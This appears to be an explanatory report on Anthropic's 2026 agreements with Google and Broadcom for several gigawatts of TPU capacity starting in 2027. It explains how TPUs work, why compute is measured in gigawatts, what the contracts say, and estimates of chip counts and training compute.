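# Anthropic's 3.5-gigawatt Google TPU expansion from 2027

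## What are TPUs, and why is computing power measured in gigawatts?

A tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a computer chip that Google designs almost exclusively for running neural networks. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, which Anthropic (2026) expects to start coming online in 2027. In a securities filing the same day, Broadcom said it would supply roughly 3.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* (2026).

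A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power. People in the industry measure computing hardware in gigawatts, by how much power it draws when it runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, equates 1.9 gigawatts with the power used by about 1.5 million average American homes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so one gigawatt is roughly what close to 800,000 homes use.

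### The chip

A neural network is, for practical purposes, a large collection of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the parameters by other numbers that represent the question, adds up the products, and repeats this layer after layer. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of these multiplications at once.

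Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* distinguishes the kinds of chip by how often they have to access memory. For each calculation, an ordinary processor (a CPU) fetches values from memory and writes the result back. Fetching is slow compared with calculating, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, has thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel and does about ten times as much work as a CPU on a typical training job. Each unit still reads its inputs from storage on the chip and writes intermediate results back there, because a GPU has to support many kinds of software.

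Google's TPUs connect their arithmetic units directly to one another in a square grid called a systolic array. The chip loads parameters into the grid and then streams data through it. Each unit multiplies and passes the result to the next unit, which adds its own product. The finished sums come out at the end, without the chip accessing memory during the multiplication. Recent TPUs have grids of 256 by 256, or 65,536 units each. This design limits the kinds of programs a TPU can run, and it can't run a word processor, for example.

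That account comes from the seller and overstates the gap. Nvidia has built dedicated matrix-multiplying units into its data-centre GPUs since 2017, and the two products now have similar specifications. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, about 10% behind Nvidia's GB200 in peak arithmetic and memory speed. They found a larger difference in cost. They estimated that Google spends about 44% less per chip to own and run Ironwood than a GB200 server would cost, and that a customer renting an Ironwood may pay up to 30% less even after Google's margin. Part of the reason is that Broadcom earns a high margin on the TPU silicon, while Nvidia earns an even higher one on the whole system, including cables and switches.

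Later tests mostly bear this out. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran an open AI model on both companies' hardware. When each user received text at a brisk reading speed, Ironwood produced a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for about 18 cents, against 22 cents on Nvidia's B200 and 28 on its B300. These figures are for 8-bit arithmetic and depend on SemiAnalysis's own model of hardware costs. Nvidia's chips keep the lead when they use less precise 4-bit numbers, at some loss of quality, because Ironwood lacks the circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

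TPUs also differ in their software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and find TPUs awkward to use. Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers and writes much of its own low-level code, so, as Patel and colleagues argued, this is less of a problem for Anthropic than it would be for a smaller customer.

### Racks and pods

No single chip can hold a leading AI model, let alone train one, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Google puts 64 Ironwood TPUs in a rack, on 16 trays of four, and wires them as a cube with four chips along each side. Each chip links directly to six others. A chip on an outer face has no neighbour on that side, so its link wraps round to a chip on the opposite face.

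Copper links connect the chips inside a cube, and optical fibre connects the cubes to each other through switches that redirect light without converting it to an electrical signal. Operators can reset the switches to join up to 144 cubes into a pod of 9,216 chips, or to bypass a broken rack. The comparable tightly connected group in Nvidia's systems has 72 GPUs. Patel and colleagues noted that customers will seldom use a whole pod as one machine, because a fault is more likely to interrupt a job that spans more chips. In late 2025 Google supported groups of up to 2,048 chips, though jobs can spread across several groups over the slower data-centre network.

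### Training and inference

AI companies use this hardware to train models and to run them. During training, the computer runs examples through the network, compares its output with a target, slightly adjusts the parameters and repeats the process for weeks or months. Training a large model requires thousands of chips working together on one job. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. This work splits into many separate jobs, and its speed often depends on how fast a chip can read the parameters from memory, since it has to read them again for each new token.

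Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported from the company's share-sale prospectus that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Research includes more than training the models that reach the public. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs.

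### Counting in gigawatts

Counting chips is a poor way to measure a fleet when the chips differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power and on-paper speed of several chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use, with Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, as the unit. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Chip | Power per chip, with its share of other computing equipment | Speed (H100 = 1) | H100 equivalents per gigawatt |
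|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210,000 |

Power is a steadier measure of computing capacity than the number of chips. A million GB200s can do nearly four times the arithmetic of a million Trainium2s, but per gigawatt, GB200s can do only about 1.6 times as much. Newer chips do more per watt, though, so a gigawatt installed in 2027 should provide more computing than one installed in 2024.

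The more practical reason for counting in gigawatts is that electricity is hard to get. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that Google could not install TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly because it lacked power. Google made this worse by often taking up to three years to sign a contract with a new data-centre landlord. Cryptocurrency miners became attractive partners because they already had large grid connections.

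"We can ship significantly more," Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip supplier Broadcom, told analysts in September 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). He doubted that customers could put the chips to work on time, and he blamed late buildings and a shortage of memory chips. Power is therefore not the only thing in short supply, but a site with a gigawatt of usable power generally also has the land, grid connection and cooling, which take longer to arrange than an order for chips.

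"A gigawatt" may mean the power drawn by the computing equipment, called IT power or critical IT load, or the power drawn by the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts site power at 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power, so the choice of meaning can change a figure by more than half. To estimate the IT power that TPUs need, Epoch multiplied the chip's rated power by about 1.74 to account for host processors, networking and other equipment, a factor it borrowed from an Nvidia system. On those assumptions, the TPUs themselves use a little over half of the IT power and between a third and a half of the site power.

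Companies often don't say which kind of power they mean. Epoch thinks it about 90% likely that OpenAI's published gigawatt figures refer to IT power, based on context, because OpenAI has not specified.

### The three companies

Google designs the TPU and writes the software that runs on it. It uses the chips for its own Gemini models, which compete with Claude, and rents them to other companies through its cloud business. Broadcom turns Google's design into a layout that a factory can build from, and adds the high-speed circuits that move data on and off the chip, the power management and the packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC then manufactures the chip. Broadcom also sells finished racks, which is why it appears in Anthropic's agreements as a separate supplier.

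Anthropic trains Claude and sells access to it, mainly to businesses. It owns very little of the hardware it uses, and divides its work among TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon remained its primary cloud provider after the April 2026 agreement. Anthropic gets TPUs in two ways, which Google Cloud (2026) described as Google's cloud services and "Google-built TPUs supplied through Broadcom". Both go back to an agreement from autumn 2025.

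### The October 2025 agreement

Anthropic had used Google's cloud since 2023. On 23 October 2025 the two companies announced a much larger commitment, which Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* valued at "tens of billions of dollars". It covered up to one million TPUs and was to bring "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) said that Anthropic would use the capacity to train and serve Claude. Neither company specified whether the gigawatt was IT power or site power. Either way, the addition was large compared with Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at about 1.4 gigawatts, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 1.9, based on an OpenAI memo to investors.

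The announcement did not mention Broadcom. A month later, Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic was buying about 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks from Broadcom for some $10 billion and renting 600,000 from Google Cloud for an estimated $42 billion. That comes to $25,000 for each chip bought and $70,000 for each chip rented, but the two prices aren't comparable because the rent also covers years of building space, electricity and upkeep, as well as Google's profit. Anthropic has to arrange the space, electricity and upkeep separately for the Broadcom racks, and it hired Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, to set them up in halls belonging to two former bitcoin miners, TeraWulf and Cipher.

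In December 2025, Tan confirmed the $10 billion order and disclosed a second from Anthropic, worth $11 billion, for delivery in late 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. If the price per chip was the same, the two orders would total about 840,000 TPUs, roughly twice the number in the original split. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had probably ordered more TPUs through Broadcom than the October plan called for.

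By autumn 2026 the hardware was arriving, but the target of having a gigawatt running within the year looked doubtful. Tan said in September that Broadcom would deliver one gigawatt of Ironwood to Anthropic in 2026, with shipments speeding up in the quarter from August to early November, and that installation was under way. The lenders paying for the racks have a slower timetable. They release money as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI projected in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that they would have paid out about $24 billion of a committed $34.5 billion by summer 2027. If payments closely track deliveries, about 30% of that hardware will still be undelivered then.

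The landlords' accounts also suggest that the build-out is in progress. TeraWulf's income from leasing space for this kind of computing nearly doubled to $63 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (NewsBTC, 2026) reported that Cipher booked its first such income in the same quarter. Rent is evidence that landlords have handed over finished halls, but those halls may not be full of working TPUs, and the rent figures don't cover the chips that Google rents out from its own data centres. The 3.5 gigawatts announced in April 2026 are in addition to all of this.

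## What did Anthropic, Google and Broadcom agree in April 2026?

The three companies each published a short account of their agreement on 6 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) and Google Cloud gave the size only as "multiple gigawatts", though Anthropic added that the vast majority would be in the United States. Only Broadcom gave a specific figure, 3.5 gigawatts, in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US-listed companies file to tell shareholders about important events.

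### What the 3.5 gigawatts cover

Broadcom wrote that Anthropic would "access through Broadcom approximately 3.5 gigawatts as part of the multiple gigawatts" it had committed to. The 3.5 gigawatts are therefore part of a larger commitment, and none of the companies gave its total size that day. The 3.5 gigawatts might not include any of the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google Cloud under the same agreement.

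Press reports soon blurred this distinction. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* described a three-way deal for about 3.5 gigawatts, one paragraph before quoting the sentence that contains "as part of". The lawyers were more careful. Davis Polk, which advised Anthropic, gave no figure in *Anthropic multi-gigawatt compute transaction*. Sullivan & Cromwell, which advised Broadcom, repeated its client's wording in *S&C Advises Broadcom on 3.5GW TPU-Based AI Compute Collaboration* (2026). Broadcom probably had more reason than Anthropic to give a number, because stock analysts estimate Broadcom's revenue from the gigawatts it expects to ship.

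None of the three accounts gives a price, a number of chips or a location, or specifies whether the gigawatts refer to IT power or site power. Broadcom filed its notice under "other events" rather than the heading for material agreements, which would have required a summary of the terms. This doesn't indicate that the agreement was tentative, because the material agreements heading doesn't apply to contracts a company makes in the ordinary course of business.

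There is also evidence that binding contracts existed by then. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October, including a financing agreement with Broadcom that took effect on 31 March 2026, six days before the announcement. The agreement covers only the fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under a separate equipment lease. Anthropic deposited cash for Broadcom's benefit in April, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The dates and parties make it likely that the lease is the contract behind the Broadcom portion, but this is an inference because neither report gives the lease's size in gigawatts.

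### The two delivery routes

Anthropic will get the new capacity by the same two routes as its earlier TPUs. On the cloud route, Anthropic deals only with Google, which runs the chips and bills Anthropic for using them. Broadcom is only Google's supplier on this route.

When Anthropic gets hardware through Broadcom, it has to find somewhere to house it, as it did with Fluidstack's help for the 2025 orders. The arrangement appears similar for the capacity that starts in 2027, judging by the equipment lease, under which Anthropic's subsidiary rents TPU hardware and pays quarterly. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus calls this approach Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land and power and run the data centres. Anthropic expects the approach to take a growing share of its spending on computing and to cost less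 in the long run than renting from cloud companies.

It is less clear what Broadcom supplies. An analyst suggested on Broadcom's June earnings call that its chips served as a backstop for the Anthropic deal. Hock Tan corrected him: "We were the ones providing the compute capacity to Anthropic," according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. On the same call, Tan and his finance chief said that Broadcom sells only chips, not racks. But Anthropic can't use the chips until someone has mounted them, cooled them and wired thousands of them together. Rijo found that the filed contracts set prices per pod, with the amounts blacked out, so Anthropic seems to be paying for assembled machines. Another company may build them from Broadcom's parts.

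Google designed the chip and is a party to the agreement, but none of the April accounts explains what Google earns when a TPU goes to Anthropic through Broadcom rather than through Google's cloud.

### The conditions

Broadcom attached three qualifications to the 3.5 gigawatts, and each of them leaves a good deal open.

Anthropic will get access to the capacity "beginning in 2027". Broadcom gave no month, schedule or end date, so it could meet those words by delivering the first hardware in December 2027 and most of the rest years later. Analysts at the bank Mizuho seem to have expected a gradual build-up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026), they estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. If the first sum pays for the one gigawatt planned for 2026, the second pays for about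 two at the same price, well short of 3.5. Tan later planned a much faster build-up, but he doubted how soon customers could install the chips, so a shipment forecast doesn't settle when Anthropic can use the capacity.

Reuters reported that Anthropic's TPU lease lasts five years. If that lease covers the 2027 expansion and its term starts on delivery, the earliest hardware would come off lease in about 2032.

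Broadcom also wrote that Anthropic's use of the capacity "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". This seems to conflict with the sentence before it, in which Anthropic has already "committed" to the capacity. Broadcom did not define success or set a threshold. The condition could mean Anthropic has a contractual right to take less capacity if sales disappoint, or it could be a warning to Broadcom's shareholders that a customer in financial trouble may stop paying.

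The terms that became public in the autumn fit a warning better, because neither arrangement appears to let Anthropic quietly take fewer chips in a bad year. KSL reported that certain missed payments or other defaults could make much of what Anthropic owes on its leases due at once. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google Cloud a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as Google delivers.

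Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counted $213.8 billion of other Anthropic arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that carry a right to terminate. Its chart of Anthropic's obligations lists the Broadcom leases separately, as committed capacity, though the redacted pages could still contain an exit clause.

In April the condition looked easy to meet. Anthropic reported in the same announcement that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent short period, scaled up to a year. Anthropic also said the number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000 in under two months. It said it was buying the capacity because of this growth.

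The last qualification is that the parties were still "in discussions with certain operational and financial partners". The operational partners are presumably companies that build or run data centres, and the financial partners are presumably lenders. So at least some of the data centres and funding were not yet secured when the deal was announced.

Broadcom did not mention in its notice that its financing agreement with Anthropic, for up to $42 billion, had already taken effect. Since that agreement allows Broadcom to bring in a financing partner, some of the talks may have been about who would take over the lending. In June Tan announced a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. According to CRN, the platform's first $35 billion went to the gigawatt that Broadcom was already supplying in 2026, not to the capacity that starts in 2027.

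### Google's separate agreements with Broadcom

Broadcom's notice also covers two contracts with Google that Anthropic is not a party to. Under a Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs for Google. Under a Supply Assurance Agreement, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031". After describing these, Broadcom introduced the Anthropic agreement with the word "separately".

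Some reports merged the Anthropic and Google agreements. Rallies' *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027*, for example, put Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts under a supply deal that runs to 2031, but Broadcom gave no such date for Anthropic. On a strict reading, the 2031 date applies only to the components agreement, not to the TPU agreement with Google. The Next Web kept Anthropic's agreement separate from Google's, but described Broadcom's place in Google's chips as secure through 2031, a stronger claim than Broadcom had made.

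Google did not promise to buy every TPU from Broadcom. When an analyst asked in June whether the Long Term Agreement guaranteed a fixed amount or a share of Google's business, Tan called the commitment "very substantial in dollars" and said he expected Google to use other suppliers too. TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google's cloud could therefore come partly from Broadcom's competitors. The contracts make it more likely that Broadcom will still be producing new TPUs at the end of the decade, but they don't reserve any of those chips for Anthropic.

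### From 3.5 gigawatts to five

Less than three weeks later, on 24 April, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, with up to $30 billion more to follow. According to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026), this expanded the agreement with Broadcom and would bring Anthropic five gigawatts from Google, compared with the earlier figure of 3.5. Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* quoted Bloomberg's report that Google Cloud would provide five gigawatts over five years and that several more could follow.

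On 6 May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* listed "a 5 GW agreement with Google and Broadcom" that starts coming online in 2027. In June, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had agreed in April to give Anthropic access to "another five gigawatts", in addition to more than one gigawatt in 2026. He did not explain why Broadcom's notice of the April agreement had given the figure as 3.5 gigawatts. By September he planned to deliver five gigawatts of a new chip, TPU 8i, in 2027 alone.

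The simplest explanation is that five gigawatts is the total, with 3.5 coming through Broadcom and about 1.5 from Google Cloud. This fits Broadcom's phrase "as part of" and Anthropic's list, which gives one figure for both companies. Anthropic wrote that list to show customers how much capacity it had secured, so it had little reason to leave anything out.

Bloomberg's wording could also mean that Google Cloud's five gigawatts come on top of Broadcom's 3.5, for a total of 8.5. The sums in the prospectus make this less likely, though the comparison is rough and rests on inference. SemiAnalysis's estimate for the TPUs that Anthropic agreed to rent from Google in October 2025 works out at $60 billion to $70 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the minimum of $121.3 billion that Anthropic owes Google would cover less than two and a half gigawatts, including the 2025 rental, which leaves between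 one and two for everything since. However, Anthropic may spend more than the minimum, and newer contracts may be cheaper. BTW Media, relaying a report by The Information, gave a price of $200 billion for about five gigawatts, or $40 billion each. It also described $200 billion as more than 40% of a $2 trillion backlog, when it would be 10%, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.

Anthropic may also have ordered more, increasing the Broadcom portion from 3.5 gigawatts to five. Tan's remarks suggest this, and he should know what Broadcom ships. He also told analysts in June that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI far exceeded what he had expected six months earlier. But on the same call he repeated the previous quarter's forecast of about ten gigawatts for all customers in 2027. If Anthropic had added 1.5 gigawatts for that year, another customer would have had to take less. Tan may instead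 have been counting TPUs that Google will install in its own cloud for Anthropic, since Broadcom supplies many of those too, in which case his five gigawatts and Anthropic's are the same capacity.

Five gigawatts is the best estimate of the total as of spring 2026. The Broadcom portion may have grown by September. The 3.5-gigawatt figure has the firmest source, a Broadcom securities filing, while the various five-gigawatt figures come from a blog post, press reports and earnings calls.

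Adding the two figures for 2026 would count many of the same racks twice, because the October 2025 total covers both routes, including Broadcom's, while Broadcom's one gigawatt covers only its own deliveries.

| Capacity | Who gave the figure | Relation to the 3.5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Well over 1 GW in 2026, both routes | Google Cloud, October 2025 | Adds to it |
| About 1 GW in 2026 through Broadcom | MarketBeat, June 2026; CRN, September 2026 | Adds to it, but overlaps with the row above |
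| 5 GW from Google and Broadcom, from 2027 | Anthropic, May 2026 | Overlaps: probably includes it |
| 5 GW from Google Cloud over five years | Business Today, April 2026 | Cannot be matched: may include it or add to it |
| 5 GW through Broadcom, from 2027 | MarketBeat, June 2026; CRN, September 2026 | Overlaps: a larger order or a wider count |
| A further 10 GW in 2028 | CRN, September 2026 | Would add to it, but is only a forecast |

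### Was it Anthropic's largest commitment?

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called the agreement "our most significant compute commitment to date". Measured in gigawatts, that description was fair on 6 April. The Broadcom portion alone was about three times the capacity that Anthropic had announced with Google the previous October.

By 24 April Anthropic had also agreed to spend $100 billion with Amazon for up to five gigawatts, Axios reported. That is roughly as much power as the whole Google and Broadcom agreement covers. Anthropic then signed a series of contracts with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns large AI data centres. The first, in May, was for only about 0.3 gigawatts, but by October the series was worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. Either side can end the arrangement at 90 days' notice from early 2027, as Cape Fear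 Advisors pointed out, so the commitment is weaker than that sum suggests.

The April agreement is probably still the largest of these commitments in dollars. Anthropic's five-year TPU lease commits it to paying $125.2 billion, compared with a minimum of $110 billion to Amazon. If the lease is the contract for the Broadcom portion, that portion alone is slightly larger than either the Amazon or the SpaceX commitment, before counting anything Anthropic owes Google for the cloud portion.

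## How much computing would 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs provide?

The 3.5 gigawatts would probably run between two and three million of Google's newest TPUs. Together they could do about as much arithmetic as seven million of Nvidia's H100s, which is more than the five best-equipped AI developers had combined at the end of 2025. These are rough estimates, because Google doesn't publish how many watts its recent TPUs draw.

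### Which chips will Anthropic get?

The April announcements described the TPUs as "next-generation" without naming a model. Broadcom was already supplying Ironwood, the seventh generation, and Google introduced the eighth 16 days later. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two chips, TPU 8t for training large models and TPU 8i for inference. Google added two more versions in November, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). TPU 8tx is for companies and governments with sensitive data. TPU 8i Max puts two chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

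The Broadcom portion will most likely use TPU 8i, the chip Hock Tan plans to deliver in 2027. Later deliveries could include a ninth-generation TPU. Ibarra and colleagues already forecast shipments of one, but Google's public list of TPUs ends with the eighth generation.

AI chips run faster when they store numbers less precisely, using fewer bits. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves, as from 16 to 8 or from 8 to 4. The table gives peak speeds in petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) operations per second.

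| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 4.6 petaflops | about 6.3 (inferred) | 5 or 10 (unclear) |
| 4-bit speed | no 4-bit circuits | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
| Main memory | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.3 TB per second | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |

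Nearly all of these figures are Google's own. The Ironwood column comes from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and two other Google engineers. The paper also gives the chip's 16-bit speed as 2.3 petaflops. The other two columns come from Gupta and Mugazambi, except for the 8-bit speeds. For the 8t, the 8-bit speed is half the 4-bit speed, since they wrote that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's throughput.

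The 8i's 8-bit speed is less certain. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reported that a pod of 1,152 chips reaches 11,600 petaflops at 8 bits. That is 10.1 petaflops per chip, the same speed Google's table gives for 4 bits. Either the 8i is no faster at 4 bits than at 8, or the 8-bit label is wrong and the true 8-bit speed is closer to 5 petaflops. Outsiders have had little chance to check, because Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four versions as "coming soon" in November 2026.

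Google rates the 8t as about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. That matches the ratio of their full-pod speeds, 121,000 petaflops for the 8t and 42,500 for Ironwood, but the 8t's speed is measured at 4 bits and Ironwood's at 8. With both at 8 bits, the 8t pod would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Some of the work can't use 4-bit numbers, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference, so the real gain in training should be between 1.4 and 2.8 times.

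Google says the 8i delivers up to 80% more inference performance per dollar than Ironwood. The 8i reads its main memory only 18% faster, so most of the improvement must come from elsewhere. It has three times as much on-chip memory, which lets it keep more of the running record of a conversation close to the arithmetic units.

Google also changed how the chips in a pod are connected, using a layout it calls Boardfly. In an Ironwood-style grid of 1,024 chips, arranged 8 by 8 by 16, a message may have to pass through up to 16 links, because the farthest chip is halfway around the ring in each dimension (4 + 4 + 8). With Boardfly, it needs at most seven. Shorter routes matter because many large models consist of separate "experts" on different chips, and each token has to travel to the right ones.

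Nvidia is still ahead chip for chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, but its current GPUs form groups of at most 576, while the 8t forms groups of up to 9,600. By 2027 the 8i will be competing with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer platform, which Google Cloud also plans to offer. Ibarra and colleagues expect the 8i to be competitive with Rubin, a forecast based on specifications rather than test results.

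### How many chips is 3.5 gigawatts?

The number of chips is the total power divided by the power needed per chip, including each chip's share of host processors and networking. Google publishes neither the chip's own power nor that share for Ironwood. Jouppi and colleagues gave the power of an Ironwood pod only as 123 times that of Google's 256-chip pod from 2017. There are at least three ways to estimate the power per chip in watts.

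The October 2025 agreement was for up to a million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt", or about one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts would run 3.5 million Ironwoods. The actual number would probably be lower, since "up to" a million chips and "well over" a gigawatt both suggest that each chip needs more than a kilowatt.

Broadcom's deliveries for 2026 suggest a slightly higher power draw per chip. Anthropic's two orders totaled an estimated 840,000 chips, and the year's deliveries totaled one gigawatt. That works out to 1.2 kilowatts per chip, so 3.5 gigawatts would power about 2.9 million Ironwoods.

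The third method starts from the power each chip uses. Google says 9,216 Ironwoods need nearly 10 megawatts, from which xpu.pub, a chip-analysis site, inferred about one kilowatt per chip. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 for the other computing equipment would raise that to 1.74 kilowatts and reduce the fleet to two million chips. But if Google's 10 megawatts already included the rest of the pod, this counts the extra equipment twice, and the true figure is about 1.1 kilowatts. The middle estimate of 1.2 kilowatts therefore looks the most plausible.

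No single wattage per chip is exactly right, because a TPU's power use depends on its mode. Google's Hot Chips slides (2025) describe a baseline power mode, a higher mode for peak performance, and a cap that keeps jobs within the data centre's available power. An operator that plans around the baseline can fit more chips into the same gigawatt than one that plans around the higher mode.

The eighth generation probably draws more power per chip than Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi claimed up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for both new chips. If they compared the new chips' 4-bit speed with Ironwood's 8-bit speed, as Google did for whole pods, the 8i needs about 9% more power than Ironwood and the 8t about 37% more. If they instead compared the two generations at the same precision, the 8t would draw about a third less power than Ironwood while doing more work, which seems less likely.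 The next table applies the first reading to the three estimates for Ironwood.

| Chips in 3.5 GW of IT power | If Ironwood needs 1.0 kW | If Ironwood needs 1.2 kW | If Ironwood needs 1.74 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 3.5 million | 2.9 million | 2.0 million |
| TPU 8i | 3.2 million | 2.7 million | 1.8 million |
| TPU 8t | 2.6 million | 2.1 million | 1.5 million |

The 8i Max has two chips on each package, so if Anthropic gets that version, it would need about half as many packages as shown in the 8i row for the same amount of computing. Chip counts in future announcements may therefore be misleading.

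### Combined speed

At 1.2 kilowatts each, 2.9 million Ironwoods could do about 1.35 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. An H100 does 1.98 × 10¹⁵, so the fleet would equal about 6.8 million H100s. The lowest and highest estimates of power draw give a range of 4.7 to 8.2 million H100s.

Replacing the Ironwoods with 8t chips doesn't change this total, because the higher speed per chip is offset by the smaller number of chips. The same is true of the 8i if its 8-bit speed is 5 petaflops. If it is 10, as heise online's pod figure implies, the total doubles to nearly 14 million H100s. A label in Google's specifications is therefore the largest source of uncertainty for the chip Anthropic is most likely to get.

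By the same estimates, Ironwood does about 1.6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's GB200. If Ironwood needs 1.74 kilowatts, its advantage shrinks to about 10%.

Epoch AI warned in its analysis of custom chips that converting to H100 equivalents is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. For inference, it helps to compare how fast the whole fleet can read its memory. 3.5 gigawatts of 8i chips would read memory only about 8% faster than 3.5 gigawatts of Ironwood, before counting any benefit from the extra on-chip memory and the new wiring.

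### What could the fleet do in 90 days?

No chip reaches its peak speed in practice, because chips wait for data and for each other, and a model's dimensions may not fit the hardware. Ibarra and colleagues gave the example of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, which does part of its work in rows of 128 numbers. Ironwood's grid is 256 units wide, so half the units multiply by zero and that part of the work can't exceed 50% of peak speed.

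Patel and colleagues use 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs. They expect Anthropic to do better than that on TPUs, so 30% is a cautious choice here. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, which gives:

1.35 × 10²² × 0.30 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁸ operations

This assumes that the whole run uses 8-bit numbers and that the 3.5 gigawatts is IT power. With 16-bit numbers, the result would be half as large. If the 3.5 gigawatts is site power, the fleet would be smaller.

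| Meaning of 3.5 GW | Power left for computing | TPU 8i chips | H100 equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 3.5 GW | 2.7 million | 6.8 million | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Site power, efficient site | 3.2 GW | 2.4 million | 6.2 million | 2.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Site power, inefficient site | 2.1 GW | 1.6 million | 4.0 million | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |

Epoch AI regards IT power as the more common meaning in the technology industry. It is also the more natural meaning for Broadcom, which sells computing hardware but not cooling. The first row is therefore the best guess.

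OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train, according to Jouppi and colleagues. The 3.5-gigawatt fleet could do 100,000 times as many in 90 days. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that this training run was around twice the size of GPT-4's. At 30% of their 16-bit speed, those H100s would do about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The fleet, also at 16 bits, could do more than 400 times as many.

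More recent runs are much larger, but the leading labs rarely publish details of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents for research and development in 2025. If OpenAI had used all of them for a single 90-day run with 8-bit numbers, the total would have been about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The 3.5-gigawatt fleet could do more than seven times that. OpenAI's actual runs were probably far smaller than this hypothetical one, because experiments also need computing power.

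### Why can't all of it train one model?

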